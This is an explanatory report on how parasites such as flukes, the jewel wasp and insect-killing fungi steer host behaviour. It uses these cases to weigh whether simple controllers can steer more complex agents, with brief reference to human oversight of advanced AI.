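# Can simple controllers steer far more complex agents? What parasite manipulation shows

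## The question, and how biologists decide that a parasite is in control

Many parasites change the behaviour of their host, the animal they live in or on. Crickets that carry a hairworm end up in water, where the worm can leave and breed. Ants infected with certain fungi climb a plant, clamp their jaws on it and die there, and the fungus then releases its spores from above. *Mind Control* (Libersat, Kaiser and Emanuel, 2018) reviews such cases in insects, with parasites ranging from viruses and fungi to worms and other insects. Biologists call a change in behaviour host manipulation when the parasite causes it and it has evolved because it helps the parasite. Viruses and fungi have no nervous system, so these cases bear on whether a simple thing can reliably steer a much more complex one.

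Some interest in that question now comes from artificial intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI models, doubts that nature offers much encouragement. At a conference in August 2025, he called a baby controlling its mother "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). By November 2026 he had softened the claim slightly, saying at lectures in Toronto that nature holds "not many examples". He also compared human supervision of a far more intelligent AI to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

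When a weaker overseer supervises a strong AI, people or a less capable model judge the AI's work, and developers use those judgements in training it and in deciding what to let it do. This becomes difficult when the overseer can no longer tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Researchers call methods for supervising AI beyond that point scalable oversight, and some of them study it by having weak models train stronger ones.

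In an interview with Lazarus (2023), *The godfather of AI*, Hinton gave three reasons why a baby can control its mother: her wiring makes the crying unbearable, she cares about the baby's welfare anyway, and the two are not so far apart in intelligence. On that account, the baby supplies a signal and the mother's brain produces nearly all of the response. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that the "maternal instinct" may not be biologically fixed, since mothers often learn their attachment over time. If so, the baby's influence depends on the history between them as well as on the mother's wiring.

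The parasites worth studying here are those whose hosts repeatedly move towards an outcome that suits the parasite. The coronavirus doesn't meet that standard, even though it has no brain and kept a large part of humanity indoors in 2020. People who stay at home infect fewer others, so the enormous change in behaviour that the virus provoked worked against its own spread. Hinton also dismissed Covid as an example in the 2023 interview, but he did so because the virus makes no decisions about what should happen and is therefore "not in charge". He seems right to dismiss it, but his reason is doubtful, because a thermostat makes no decisions of that kind either and still controls the temperature of a room.

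### What counts as steering

In this report, a system is simple if it has few parts and few ways to respond, and complex if it has many interacting parts that let it behave in many different ways depending on circumstances. Steering a system means pushing it towards a particular outcome more reliably than chance would, when that outcome would not have happened anyway.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar definition of control: the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to reach them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. A controller also needs a working loop in which it senses the state of the world, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again. The paper's running example is an office that someone wants to keep within two degrees of 20°C. The thermostat measures the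 temperature and switches the heating on or off, but a person chose the target temperature.

Natural selection plays that person's role for a parasite. Parasites that happened to alter their hosts in useful ways left more descendants, which produced organisms built as if they had a goal. "Goal" here does not imply awareness. Chin and colleagues use the word in the same functional way when they say that companies have goals.

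Engineers distinguish open-loop from closed-loop control. Open-loop control acts without checking the result, like a heater on a timer or a venom that acts the same way whatever the victim does next. Closed-loop control corrects itself from what it observes, as the thermostat does, and as a parasite would if it altered its secretions in response to the host's movements. Chin and colleagues argue that a single action, or a fixed schedule of actions, often fails because the surroundings keep changing. They also adopt the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which states that a controller needs enough capacity to counteract the disturbances that would push it off its goal.

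Ashby's law may not prevent a simple controller from steering a more complex agent. A fluke cannot have a separate response to everything that might happen to a fish, but it may not need one if the outcome it requires is narrow and the fish's own nervous system keeps dealing with currents, obstacles and food.

Hinton's claim is about intelligence, which is not the same as complexity. Most of the hosts in this literature are insects, and insects do more than react by reflex. Libersat and colleagues cite an experiment in which fruit flies had to choose between two concentrations of one odour. The flies weighed the evidence, taking longer and making more mistakes when the concentrations were close than when they were far apart. Still, a cricket cannot suspect that a worm is steering it or work out how to stop the worm, whereas an AI model might be able to do the equivalent. The parasite is also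 not always simpler than its host. A wasp that stings a cockroach is an insect too, with a brain of the same general kind. Such a case can show how little input is needed to redirect an animal, but it doesn't show a simple animal controlling a more complex one.

### Four explanations for a changed animal

Wasps like that one are parasitoids, parasites whose young kill the host as a normal part of their development. The evolutionary idea behind all these cases is the extended phenotype, a term the biologist Richard Dawkins introduced in a 1982 book of that name. An organism's phenotype is the set of traits that its genes help to produce, such as its colour or the shape of its wings. Dawkins argued that the effects of an organism's genes extend beyond its body. A beaver's dam, for example, is a product of beaver genes, and selection can shape it as it shapes the beaver's teeth. Likewise, if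 a parasite's genes change how its host moves, and that change passes more copies of those genes to the next generation, then the host's movement is part of the parasite's phenotype.

A ladybird that guards a wasp cocoon is a good illustration. The wasp *Dinocampus coccinellae* inserts one egg into the beetle. After about 20 days the larva comes out and spins a cocoon between the beetle's legs, and the beetle stays on top of it, twitching. According to Libersat and colleagues, when a predatory lacewing is nearby, roughly 65% of cocoons under a living ladybird survive, compared with at most 15% of those that are alone or under a dead one. The twitching apparently comes from a virus that the wasp injects with the egg and that invades the beetle's nervous tissue. So the guarding may be an extended phenotype of the virus as much as of the wasp.

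Such stories are hard to prove. *Behavioral Parasitology*, a university textbook chapter, therefore distinguishes behavioural modification from manipulation. Behavioural modification is any change that a parasite's presence causes, whether or not anyone gains from it, while manipulation is a stronger claim. Suppose that infected fish spend more time near the surface of a pond, where birds can catch them, and that the parasite needs to get into a bird. Manipulation would explain this, but the fish might simply be ill and short of oxygen because of damaged gills. They might be seeking warmer water that helps them fight the infection. Or fish that already preferred the surface might have met more of the parasite's larvae there.

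Lafferty and Morris (1996), in *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation*, note that hosts may change their behaviour to get rid of parasites or to make up for the energy that parasites take. Weinersmith, Nadler and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Infections with Euhaplorchis californiensis and a Small Cyathocotylid Increase Conspicuous Behaviors*, stress that the behaviour may have led to the infection, a possibility that studies of naturally infected animals cannot easily rule out. The explanations can overlap. A host's defence can also help the parasite, as when a cough clears the patient's airways and spreads the infection. A side effect of illness can become manipulation if selection later strengthens it.

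Robert Poulin, a parasitologist, objected in *Adaptive changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals* (1995) that researchers called changes adaptive on intuition. He proposed four conditions. The change should be complex, because damage to an animal rarely produces an elaborate new routine. It should show signs of "purposive design", meaning a close fit between what the host does and what the parasite or host needs. It is more likely to be an adaptation if it has arisen independently in several lineages. And it must be shown to raise the fitness, roughly the reproductive success, of the parasite or host. This report counts a change as manipulation only if it raises the parasite's fitness.

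Poulin compared the published cases with this list and found that few met more than two of the conditions. Most of the changes were simple increases or decreases in something the animal already did, and most had not been shown to benefit either the parasite or the host.

The complexity requirement is the most debatable of the four. It helps to exclude accidents, but it also counts against a parasite that gets what it needs by increasing or reducing an existing behaviour. Those cases are some of the most interesting for understanding how a simple controller could work at all.

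### A short test: the killifish and its fluke

*Euhaplorchis californiensis* is a fluke, a parasitic flatworm, that lives in three hosts in California's salt marshes. Adult flukes breed in fish-eating birds, and their eggs fall into the marsh with the birds' droppings. Horn snails eat the eggs. Larvae leave the snails, find a killifish and form cysts on the surface of its brain, often more than a thousand. The cycle starts again when a bird eats the fish.

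Lafferty and Morris put killifish from an infected and an uninfected population into one aquarium. They watched each fish for half an hour, without knowing which fish carried parasites, and counted conspicuous acts such as dashing to the surface or rolling over so that a silvery side caught the light. Infected fish averaged 21 such acts and uninfected fish 5.3. Infected fish with more cysts behaved more conspicuously.

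The field experiment used two net pens in a lagoon, each with 95 infected and 53 uninfected fish. Netting kept birds from feeding in one pen, and the other was open to herons and egrets. Over 20 days, the covered pen lost four infected and three uninfected fish. Lafferty and Morris estimated that birds in the open pen ate infected fish at 10 to 30 times the rate of uninfected fish. The size of that difference is uncertain because only four uninfected fish disappeared from the open pen, one more than from the covered pen.

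These fish had caught their parasites in the wild. The infected and uninfected fish came from different places, and every infected fish in the aquarium also had a second species of fluke in its liver. Weinersmith and colleagues instead hatched killifish in the laboratory from parents whose population lives alongside the parasite. They then exposed the young fish to larvae once or twice a week for half their lives, to imitate exposure in a marsh. Infection did cause conspicuous behaviour, so behaviour that preceded infection cannot be the whole explanation. But the increase was 1.8-fold, whereas the wild-caught fish in the 1996 study had shown a fourfold difference. Weinersmith and colleagues suggest that the effect may be clearest when a predator is attacking, which their tanks could not reproduce.

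They also found that a different fluke, which settles in muscle and connective tissue and needs to reach the same birds, raised conspicuous behaviour 2.5-fold, an effect at least as large as the brain fluke's. This is awkward because the brain looks like the ideal place from which to control a fish, and Helland-Riise, Vindas and colleagues (2020), in *Brain-encysting trematodes (Euhaplorchis californiensis) decrease raphe serotonergic activity in California killifish*, found that the brain fluke lowers the activity of serotonin, a signalling chemical, in the fish's brain. Perhaps the two species manipulate the fish by different routes, or perhaps a heavy infection makes a fish twitch wherever the flukes are.

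The killifish case meets some of Poulin's conditions better than others. The change in behaviour isn't very complex, since uninfected fish also surface, only less often. It fits the parasite's needs well, because flashing near the surface would attract a bird that hunts by sight. The muscle fluke belongs to a different family, so it may count as an independent origin, provided that its effect is manipulation and not irritation. The evidence of benefit is the strongest part, though it combines two experiments. One showed that infection changes behaviour and the other that birds eat more infected fish, but neither followed the same fish from experimental infection to being eaten by a bird. Manipulation remains the best explanation, and it has better support here than in most cases, since only about a tenth of recent studies of worms transmitted in this way infected their animals experimentally.

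If the fluke does control the fish, it does so loosely. Neither experiment produced evidence that the cysts respond to what the fish is doing, so open-loop control is the simpler assumption. The fluke also doesn't need to succeed with any particular fish, as long as birds across the marsh eat infected fish more often than they otherwise would.

### The nervous system of an insect

Most of the other hosts have a nervous system laid out quite differently from a fish's. An insect's nerve cells sit in a chain of clusters called ganglia. Libersat and colleagues describe two ganglia in a cockroach's head, the brain and the subesophageal ganglion below it. The ganglia of the thorax, the middle part of the body that carries the legs and wings, contain the circuits that produce the rhythms of walking and flying. The head largely governs whether and when those rhythms run. Neuromodulators, chemicals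 such as dopamine and octopamine, change how whole circuits respond, so a small amount in the right place can shift what the animal is inclined to do. The central complex, deep in the brain, combines information from the senses and helps prepare movement. Some of its cells fire faster just before a cockroach starts walking, and stimulating it makes the animal more likely to walk.

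## The jewel wasp and the cockroach: removing the drive to walk

The jewel wasp, *Ampulex compressa*, raises each of its young on a live American cockroach. Most wasps that hunt this way paralyse their prey, but the cockroach is larger than the wasp and would be very hard to move to a nest if paralysed. So the wasp leaves it able to walk but takes away its tendency to start walking. Libersat and Gal (2014), in *Wasp Voodoo Rituals, Venom-Cocktails, and the Zombification of Cockroach Hosts*, say this is probably the only case where it is well understood how a wasp changes its host's behaviour through the nervous system.

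### The attack

The wasp grabs the cockroach by the shield behind its head, or by the base of a wing, and stings it in the thorax. The venom contains GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells, and disables the front legs for a few minutes. While those legs are disabled, the wasp pushes its stinger through the soft skin of the neck into the head. It then leaves to look for a burrow. The cockroach could still run, but it stays and cleans itself for about half an hour.

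When the wasp returns, it bites through both of the cockroach's antennae and drinks from the stumps. The cockroach doesn't resist. The wasp takes hold of one stump and walks backwards, and the cockroach follows it into the burrow. There the wasp glues an egg to one of the cockroach's middle legs, blocks the entrance with leaves and pebbles, and flies away. A larva hatches two or three days later and feeds through a hole near the base of the leg. It then enters the body, eats the internal organs and kills the cockroach. The adult wasp emerges about a month later.

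Kenneth Catania, a neurobiologist at Vanderbilt University, found another step by filming the egg-laying from below. He explained in *The Epic, Absurdly Complex Battle between a Zombie Maker and Its Victim* (Scientific American, 2021) that before the wasp lays, it stings three more times, into the ganglion that controls the middle legs. Within seconds the leg on the wasp's side straightens, exposing the place where the egg has to go. Catania suspects that acetylcholine, which excites the nerve cells that drive the leg, is responsible, but nobody has confirmed it.

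### How the wasp finds the brain

Frederic Libersat's laboratory at Ben-Gurion University, which has done most of the work on this venom, traced it by injecting wasps with radioactive amino acids. The wasps built these into their venom, making it detectable in the cockroaches they stung. *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior* (Rana, Adams and Libersat, 2023) reports that about 80% of the venom in the head was in the brain, centred on the central complex, and the other 20% was in the subesophageal ganglion below.

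These targets are small, and the stinger enters the neck at a different point each time, depending on how the wasp has gripped its prey. Gal, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Sensory Arsenal on the Stinger of the Parasitoid Jewel Wasp*, found touch sensors along the stinger and tested their function. The sting took an untreated wasp 1.2 minutes. After the researchers destroyed the sensors with liquid nitrogen, it took 19.9 minutes. Normal wasps also searched far longer, often at least ten times as long, when the cockroach's brain was missing.

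The researchers then put pellets of agarose, a jelly, where the brain had been. When the pellet was soft, the wasp kept searching and released no detectable venom, but when it was firm, the wasp stung for the usual time and left venom in the jelly. Silencing a real brain with a nerve poison made no difference to the sting, but mashing the brain in place prolonged it. The wasp apparently recognises a brain by its firmness, whether or not the brain is working.

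So the head sting is under closed-loop control, with the wasp adjusting the stinger until it meets the right resistance. But the wasp checks only the stinger's position, and it can be wrong about that, as when an experimenter used a piece of jelly to mimic the brain's firmness. In an ordinary cockroach, firmness is presumably a reliable sign of the brain.

The wasp also searches for the lower target, the sub-esophageal ganglion. In *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion*, Gal and Libersat (2010) removed this ganglion from some cockroaches before the wasp attacked. The head sting then lasted 196 seconds on average, compared with 39 seconds in cockroaches given a sham operation.

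### Which part of the head matters

Gal and Libersat concluded that the subesophageal ganglion was the important target. They injected procaine, a local anaesthetic that temporarily blocks nerve signals, into this ganglion in unstung cockroaches. The cockroaches' walking time in a ten-minute trial fell from 4.4 minutes to 0.4, and they recovered within an hour. Venom milked from wasps and injected into the same ganglion had a similar effect. When touched, the venom-injected cockroaches ran 1.5 cm, while the controls ran 27 cm. In stung cockroaches, nerve cells in the ganglion fired at about half the normal rate. Injecting either substance into the brain did not reduce walking.

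That last result is odd, because the brain receives most of the venom, and later work from the same laboratory contradicts it. Emanuel and Libersat (2017), in *Do Quiescence and Wasp Venom-Induced Lethargy Share Common Neuronal Mechanisms in Cockroaches?*, report that procaine or venom injected into the central complex is enough to cause a pronounced drop in spontaneous walking. The size of the injection may explain the difference. The researchers injected about 100 nanolitres (billionths of a litre) into the brain in 2010 and 9 nanolitres into the central complex in 2017. Some parts of an insect's brain promote walking and others suppress it, so the larger injection could have affected both, and the effects could have cancelled out.

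Independent evidence also indicates that the central complex promotes walking. *On the Role of the Head Ganglia in Posture and Walking in Insects* (Emanuel, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) describes recordings in which activity in the central complex rose and fell with a cockroach's stepping rate. It also describes fruit flies with a malformed central complex, which walked less than normal flies. The subesophageal ganglion may matter too, but the effects of procaine there are hard to interpret because, as Rana, Adams and Libersat point out, it also blocks signals descending through the ganglion from the brain. They think venom in the subesophageal ganglion is probably enough to suppress walking, and that the larger dose in the brain may be critical for the full lethargic state.

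### What the venom does there

Rana, Adams and Libersat recorded from nerve cells in the central complex while they injected 27 nanolitres of venom. Firing dropped at once, from 6.3 to 2.9 spikes a second over the first ten minutes. It then rebounded for about 20 minutes, roughly when an intact cockroach would be grooming, before falling again and staying low until the recording ended at two hours. Salt water caused no such change. Procaine silenced the cells, but they had recovered by 80 minutes, so the long decline after venom wasn't simply due to the animal dying on the apparatus.

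The effect also appeared further down the nervous system. In cockroaches stung four to six hours earlier, the nerves running from the head to the thorax carried about a third fewer signals than in unstung ones. Ninety minutes after an injection of venom, the nerve cell that keeps tension in a hind-leg muscle was firing up to 60% less. A plausible chain of effects runs from the central complex through the neck to the legs, but Rana and colleagues say they cannot prove causality. For the first ten minutes, the leg's nerve cell also fired more while the central complex fired less, which doesn't fit a simple version of this chain.

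The evidence on grooming is better, because the experimenters could both increase and reduce it. The venom contains dopamine, and insects have two families of dopamine receptor, D1-like and D2-like. In *Parasitoid wasp venom manipulates host innate behavior via subtype-specific dopamine receptor activation*, Nordio, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) injected the central complex of unstung cockroaches with a drug that activates the D1-like receptors. The animals groomed more, which didn't happen with a drug for the D2-like receptors. When the researchers blocked both families and let a wasp sting the cockroaches six hours later, the animals groomed much less than stung cockroaches usually do. Grooming stayed at the usual level if the researchers had first shielded the D1-like receptors from the blocking drug, but not if they had shielded the D2-like receptors.

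The grooming is less clearly manipulation in the strict sense, since it may not help the wasp. Libersat and Gal suggest that it keeps the cockroach in one place until the lethargy sets in, or that it cleans off fungi and mites that could harm the egg. It could also be a side effect of the venom.

Dopamine seems to matter for the lethargy as well, though perhaps only for how long it lasts. Two hours after the sting, cockroaches with blocked dopamine receptors failed to run away, just like other stung cockroaches, so something else in the venom must be able to start the lethargy. A day later they escaped normally. Nordio and colleagues report that blocking the receptors shortened the lethargy from five to seven days to one or two, and conclude that dopamine signalling is necessary for the long-term state.

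Another possibility is that the venom interferes with octopamine, a neuromodulator. When researchers injected a drug that imitates octopamine into the brains of stung cockroaches, it partly restored walking. But the drug also made unstung cockroaches walk more, so it may have increased walking in general without reversing what the venom had done. The result is therefore only weak evidence for the octopamine explanation, but it does show that a stung cockroach still has what it needs to walk.

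The venom may exploit a state that the cockroach already has. When both antennae touch the walls of a small space, a cockroach often slumps and stops moving, which probably helps it avoid predators in daylight. Emanuel and Libersat compared this resting state with the effect of the sting. Awake cockroaches ran at the first touch of a brush in all 42 trials. Resting ones nearly always ran eventually, but needed about three touches on average. Stung ones escaped in only 3 of 29 trials. The nerve cell that maintains posture fired 18 times a second in awake animals, 8 in resting ones and 2 in stung ones.

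Emanuel and Libersat speculate that the stung state is an extreme version of the resting one and that the wasp has evolved to use the same circuit. This would help explain how an injection of venom can produce such an orderly result, since the cockroach would supply most of the organisation. But the two states are not identical. Resting cockroaches woke by themselves within about ten minutes, and their posture cell kept a regular rhythm that the stung animals had lost. Similar behaviour and firing rates don't establish that the circuit is the same.

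### What the venom leaves alone

A stung cockroach rights itself immediately when turned on its back, and it can fly if suspended in the air. If dropped into water, it starts to swim with normal coordination between its legs, but it stops much sooner than an unstung cockroach and then floats. Summaries often list swimming among the behaviours that the venom spares, which is true of the cockroach's ability to swim but not of how long it keeps swimming.

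The same is true of running away. Libersat and Gal describe an experiment that measured the voltage of electric shock to the feet needed to make a cockroach flee. Two to four hours after the sting, this voltage was 48 times higher than in controls. Once the shock was strong enough, the stung cockroach ran with its legs properly coordinated. The venom therefore makes walking harder to start and sustain, but leaves the ability to walk intact.

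The stung cockroach ignores the wasp even though its nerves still detect injury. Rana, Emanuel and colleagues (2022), in *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom*, applied heat to the abdomen and found that the nerve cells carrying injury signals towards the brain responded as strongly in stung cockroaches as in unstung ones. The response changed in the central complex. Before venom, a laser pulse long enough to make a cockroach flee kept cells there active for about a second. After venom, they stayed active for half a second, and the total strength of their response was similar to the normal response to a pulse too short to make a cockroach flee.

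The central complex looks like a control point, a place where a small input changes behaviour a great deal. Researchers who add a direction to an AI model's internal activity are looking for something comparable. But the venom is less selective than the cockroach's behaviour suggests. It reduced central complex cells' responses to light by 45% to 80%, depending on cell type, and it also changes the cockroach's metabolism. Much of the precision may come from where the wasp injects it, since venom in the head can reduce the signals that activate the thorax's walking circuits without damaging those circuits.

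The control is also narrow in that the head venom doesn't make the cockroach head for a burrow. The wasp finds the burrow, pulls the cockroach by the antenna and steers around obstacles, while the cockroach's thorax moves the legs.

The wasp needs its own brain to hunt, aim the stinger, lead the cockroach and place the egg. The only simple part is the venom, a fixed mixture that acts open-loop and keeps working for days after the wasp has left. Without the wasp, the venom would only make the cockroach groom itself and sit still for a few days before recovering. A fixed input can therefore suppress one tendency in a complex animal for a long time, but getting the cockroach to a particular place took a second insect, which corrected the cockroach's course all the way.

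### Cockroaches that get away

The manipulation depends on the wasp stinging the cockroach in the head, and a cockroach that sees the attack coming can often prevent that. *How Not to Be Turned into a Zombie* (Catania, 2018) describes the defence. The cockroach stands tall on its spiny legs, which lifts its neck out of reach, and kicks the wasp in the head with a hind leg. If the wasp still gets a grip, the cockroach pushes the stinger away with its legs, stabs with its spines, and may bite the wasp's abdomen while its brain is being stung.

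Catania filmed 55 encounters in a small chamber. Sloat's *Scientific Video Shows Cockroach Kicking Wasp to Prevent Its Zombification* gives the fullest account of the results. Twenty-eight cockroaches put up no defence, and wasps stung 24 of them within three minutes. Of the 27 that fought, wasps stung 10, and the other 17 (63%) held out for at least three minutes, which Catania counted as success. Across all 55 encounters, wasps failed to sting within three minutes in 21 (38%).

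The comparison probably overstates how much the fighting itself helps. The cockroaches weren't assigned to fight or not, so the ones that fought may simply have been more alert. Wasps needed only about 11 seconds on average to overcome those that failed to notice them in time, according to Science News' *How roaches fight off wasps that turn their victims into zombies* (2018). The chamber could bias the result in the other direction, since Catania thinks that in the wild the wasp would probably give up after such a fight or the cockroach would escape. Young cockroaches had little chance in the chamber whatever they did. In *Karate kicks keep cockroaches from becoming zombies, wasp chow* (2018), a Vanderbilt release, Catania says that a wasp facing strong resistance usually "figures out" that there is a smaller cockroach to be had, so it can lose a fight and still find a victim.

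Even after a successful sting, the wasp's larva may not survive. When it hatches, it can feed through only one soft patch of the cockroach's skin, and it usually dies if it misses by a fraction of a millimetre. The mother finds this patch with tiny hairs on the tip of her abdomen. When Catania shaved these hairs off, wasps had trouble placing their eggs, and larvae that hatched in the wrong place usually died.

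In the laboratory, a stung cockroach returns to normal activity three to seven days after the sting if the wasp lays no egg or an experimenter removes the egg or larva. Normally the larva has killed the cockroach and begun to pupate by about the sixth day, so the venom's effects don't last much longer than the larva needs them to.

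## Fungi and viruses that make insects climb before they die

Unlike the jewel wasp, fungi and viruses have no brain, but some of them make insects climb to a raised spot shortly before dying. Biologists call this summit disease. Climbing helps a parasite that spreads from its host's corpse, because spores or virus particles released from a height can reach a wider area. The best-studied parasites that do this, each in quite a different way, are a fungus that infects flies, a distantly related fungus that infects ants, and a family of viruses that infect caterpillars.

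### A fly's last hours

A spore of the fungus *Entomophthora muscae* lands on a fly, gets through its skin and multiplies in its blood, feeding first on the fly's fat-storing tissue. The fly usually dies four or five days later, around sunset. Before dying, it climbs, extends its mouthparts, which glue it to the surface, and raises its wings. Some hours after the fly dies, the fungus grows out through its skin and shoots spores into the air, unobstructed by the raised wings.

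Biologists have known about these flies for more than 160 years, but they could do little to study the cause until they found a strain of the fungus that infects the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, in which geneticists can silence or activate chosen nerve cells. In *Neural mechanisms of parasite-induced summiting behavior in ‘zombie’ Drosophila*, Elya, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2023) tracked the position and speed of 128 flies at a time. They put each fly in a chamber 65 mm long and 5 mm wide, sloped at 30 degrees, with food at the lower end.

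Flies with a fatal infection stayed near the food and hardly moved until about two and a half hours before death. Their average speed then rose from 0.18 to 0.87 mm a second, peaking about an hour before they died, and on average they moved up the chamber. Uninfected flies that died of hunger or thirst did not speed up in this way.

The climb depended heavily on where the flies started. When the researchers laid the chambers flat, infected flies left the food at the same stage and at much the same speed as on a slope. When the food was at the top of the slope, they moved down. A fly at the closed end of a chamber can only go one way, so a burst of running takes it away from that end whether or not it tends to climb. To remove this effect, the researchers built longer chambers with food in the middle. In these, infected flies drifted slightly upwards on a slope and stayed centred on the flat,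 so the fungus seems to produce some preference for going up.

Most of the effect, though, is extra running. Outdoors that may be enough, because a fly that starts on the ground or on low-lying food tends to end up higher if it moves around a lot. Elya and colleagues suggest that it may be easier for a parasite to evolve a way to raise activity in general than a way to act on the specific circuits that make a fly walk against gravity. They scored summiting by a fly's extra running in its last hours, which correlated only weakly with how far it climbed, so their experiments on the fly's brain explain the running better than the height.

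### The circuit behind the running

To find out what the running depends on, Elya and colleagues used 103 genetic tools to direct a toxin to different groups of fly nerve cells and silence them. They also tested 101 strains with defects in particular genes. Most changes had no clear effect. The largest reductions in running pointed to the circadian clock, which keeps roughly 24-hour time inside the body, and the pars intercerebralis, a part of the brain that helps control hormone release.

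A group of about 12 cells stood out, nearly all of them in the pars intercerebralis. These cells connect to the corpora allata, small glands that make juvenile hormone, which affects insect development and behaviour. Silencing the cells reduced the burst of running by 60%. Destroying the glands genetically reduced it by 60% in one experiment and 72% in another, and a drug that kills the glands' cells reduced it by up to 70%.

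The results for the clock were less consistent. Elya and colleagues focused on clock cells called DN1p, of which a fly has about 15 on each side of the brain. Silencing many of them reduced the running by about a quarter, but silencing the whole group had no apparent effect, and silencing a smaller subset increased the running. Perhaps some of these cells promote the burst of running and others restrain it.

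The researchers also activated the cells in flies that had never met the fungus. They gave the cells a channel that opens in warm conditions, then raised the temperature for two hours in the middle of the day, when fruit flies normally rest. Flies with activated clock cells moved about 29 times as fast on average as their untreated siblings, and flies with activated hormone-controlling cells moved about 10 times as fast. A healthy fly therefore already has a circuit that can produce sustained running. It is less certain that the fungus activates the circuit this way, because nobody has yet recorded the activity of these cells in a dying fly.

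The role of juvenile hormone is the least supported part of this explanation. The experiments make a good case that the glands are necessary, but it is still an inference that they matter because they release the hormone. If they do, giving flies a substitute should increase the running, or at least restore it in flies whose glands no longer work. The researchers tried two substitutes, and neither had either effect. They suspect that the fly needs a sudden surge of the hormone in its last hours, which their treatments couldn't imitate, or that the fungus broke the substitutes down first. They also didn't measure the hormone itself, because their chemical analysis wasn't suited to detecting it.

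### Fungus in the brain and something in the blood

Flies are hard to examine during the running because it lasts only a few hours and isn't obvious to a person watching. Elya and colleagues trained a program to recognise the running from a fly's recent movements and had it email an experimenter when the running began.

In the three fly brains that were mapped, between 27% and 41% of the fungal cells were in the region that contains the pars intercerebralis. Very few were in the central complex, one of the targets of the jewel wasp's venom. The fungal cells seemed to push nerve tissue aside without eating it, and the cells that connect to the hormone glands looked normal. In the abdomen, however, the fungus had destroyed the gut and reproductive organs of flies that were still walking normally.

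The fungus crowds into this region at least a day before the running starts, so its presence there can't be the immediate trigger. The location is suggestive, but Elya and colleagues say it could even be a coincidence. They therefore looked for a signal in the blood. They injected healthy males with blood from either flies that had begun to run or infected flies that hadn't. Males given blood from running flies travelled 37% further, though the difference appeared only between 80 and 90 minutes after the injection. When the researchers repeated the experiment with females that had been near the fungus, the difference was 44% and appeared somewhat earlier.

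Elya and colleagues call this direct evidence that something in the blood causes summiting, which slightly overstates the result. In both experiments, they ran a separate statistical test at each point in time, and the differences only just passed the usual threshold, so either result alone could be due to chance. The two experiments used different recipients and agreed, which makes chance less likely. A small effect is also expected, because a fly yields very little blood and the recipient's own blood dilutes it. The running flies' blood contained three compounds that the other flies' blood lacked, but the researchers couldn't identify them, and they don't know whether the active substance comes from the fungus or the fly.

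A substance in the blood would also have to reach the brain. Flies have a barrier that keeps many compounds in the blood away from nerve tissue, and it leaked in 59% of visibly infected flies, compared with 10% of flies that had never been exposed to the fungus. The leak may simply be a consequence of illness. The barrier also leaked in most flies in a group that had been exposed to the fungus, though not all of that group had a confirmed infection.

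### The fungus keeps its own time

With twelve hours of light a day, about 90% of the infected flies in the 2023 study died between seven and twelve hours after the lights came on. Torres Ulloa, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence that Entomophthora muscae controls the timing of host death*, found that the fly's clock doesn't set the hour of death, although its clock cells affect the running. They infected flies with no working clock and flies whose clocks run on 17-hour or 30-hour cycles. In constant darkness, all of them died on much the same schedule as normal flies. Deaths on successive days came roughly 21 hours apart, whereas a normal fly's clock has a cycle of a little over 24 hours.

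The obvious alternative is that the fungus has its own clock. When the researchers grew it in a liquid without fly tissue, the activity of 57 of its genes rose and fell over the day, both in constant darkness and under a normal light cycle. Most peaked around sunset. The samples covered only one day, so they are weak evidence for the length of the cycle, but together with the results from the fly mutants, they make a fungal clock the most likely explanation.

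This fits with the earlier study, in which three different mutations in a central gene of the fly's clock each reduced the burst of running by at least 62%. One of them was also among the mutations that left the time of death unchanged in the 2025 study, so an infected fly can die on time without running first. The fungus therefore appears to determine when the fly dies, while the fly's own clock system helps to produce the running.

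This looks like open-loop control, run by a timer that daylight can reset. Nothing suggests that the fungus detects whether the fly has climbed.

The timer depends on light. In constant light, deaths were spread over the whole day. Light also matters at the start of infection, for reasons nobody understands. When Torres Ulloa and colleagues gave flies a single twelve-hour period of light, the fungus killed 70% of them if the light came in the first 24 hours of infection, but at most 22% if it came later. Food and temperature can also disrupt the process. In the 2023 study, flies without sugar on their last day died at the usual hour but never had the burst of running, and at 28°C both the summiting and the later growth of the fungus out of the corpse largely failed.

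Strains of *E. muscae* infect many species of fly. Elya and colleagues think this may be why the fungus acts through the clock system. The circuits that move the legs may differ between species, but every fly has a clock that strongly affects when it moves.

### Ants that bite and don't let go

The fungi that infect ants, of the genus *Ophiocordyceps*, need the ant to die outside its nest because ants quickly remove their dead and the fungus takes time to grow the stalk that releases its spores. Hughes, Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, followed infected carpenter ants in a rainforest in Thailand. This species nests about 20 metres up in the canopy, and infected ants die clamped to the underside of a leaf about 25 cm above the soil. In this forest, the ants therefore die far below where they started,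 although people describe them as climbing to their deaths.

Hughes and colleagues found infected ants walking alone on low plants in the morning. The ants wandered without any obvious direction and had convulsions that often made them fall to the ground, and then they climbed another small plant. The researchers also put 13 healthy ants on the ground. A spider caught one, and the rest headed back up to the canopy, taking about half an hour to reach a tree trunk. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the falls keep infected ants near the forest floor, where conditions suit the fungus. If so, the fungus only has to keep interrupting any return to the canopy until it's time for the ant to bite, and doesn't need to give the ant a route.

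The researchers recorded the bite in 16 ants, and all of them bit close to noon. Healthy ants of this species don't bite leaves. An infected ant can live for another six hours with its jaws in the leaf, but it does very little except twitch its legs.

Sections through the heads of ten biting ants showed fungal cells packed between the fibres of the jaw muscles and around the brain, but not inside the brain or the muscle fibres. The muscles were wasting away, and many fibres were stretched or had come loose from the head. *Specialist and Generalist Fungal Parasites Induce Distinct Biochemical Changes* argues that chemicals from the fungus are the simplest explanation for the wasting.

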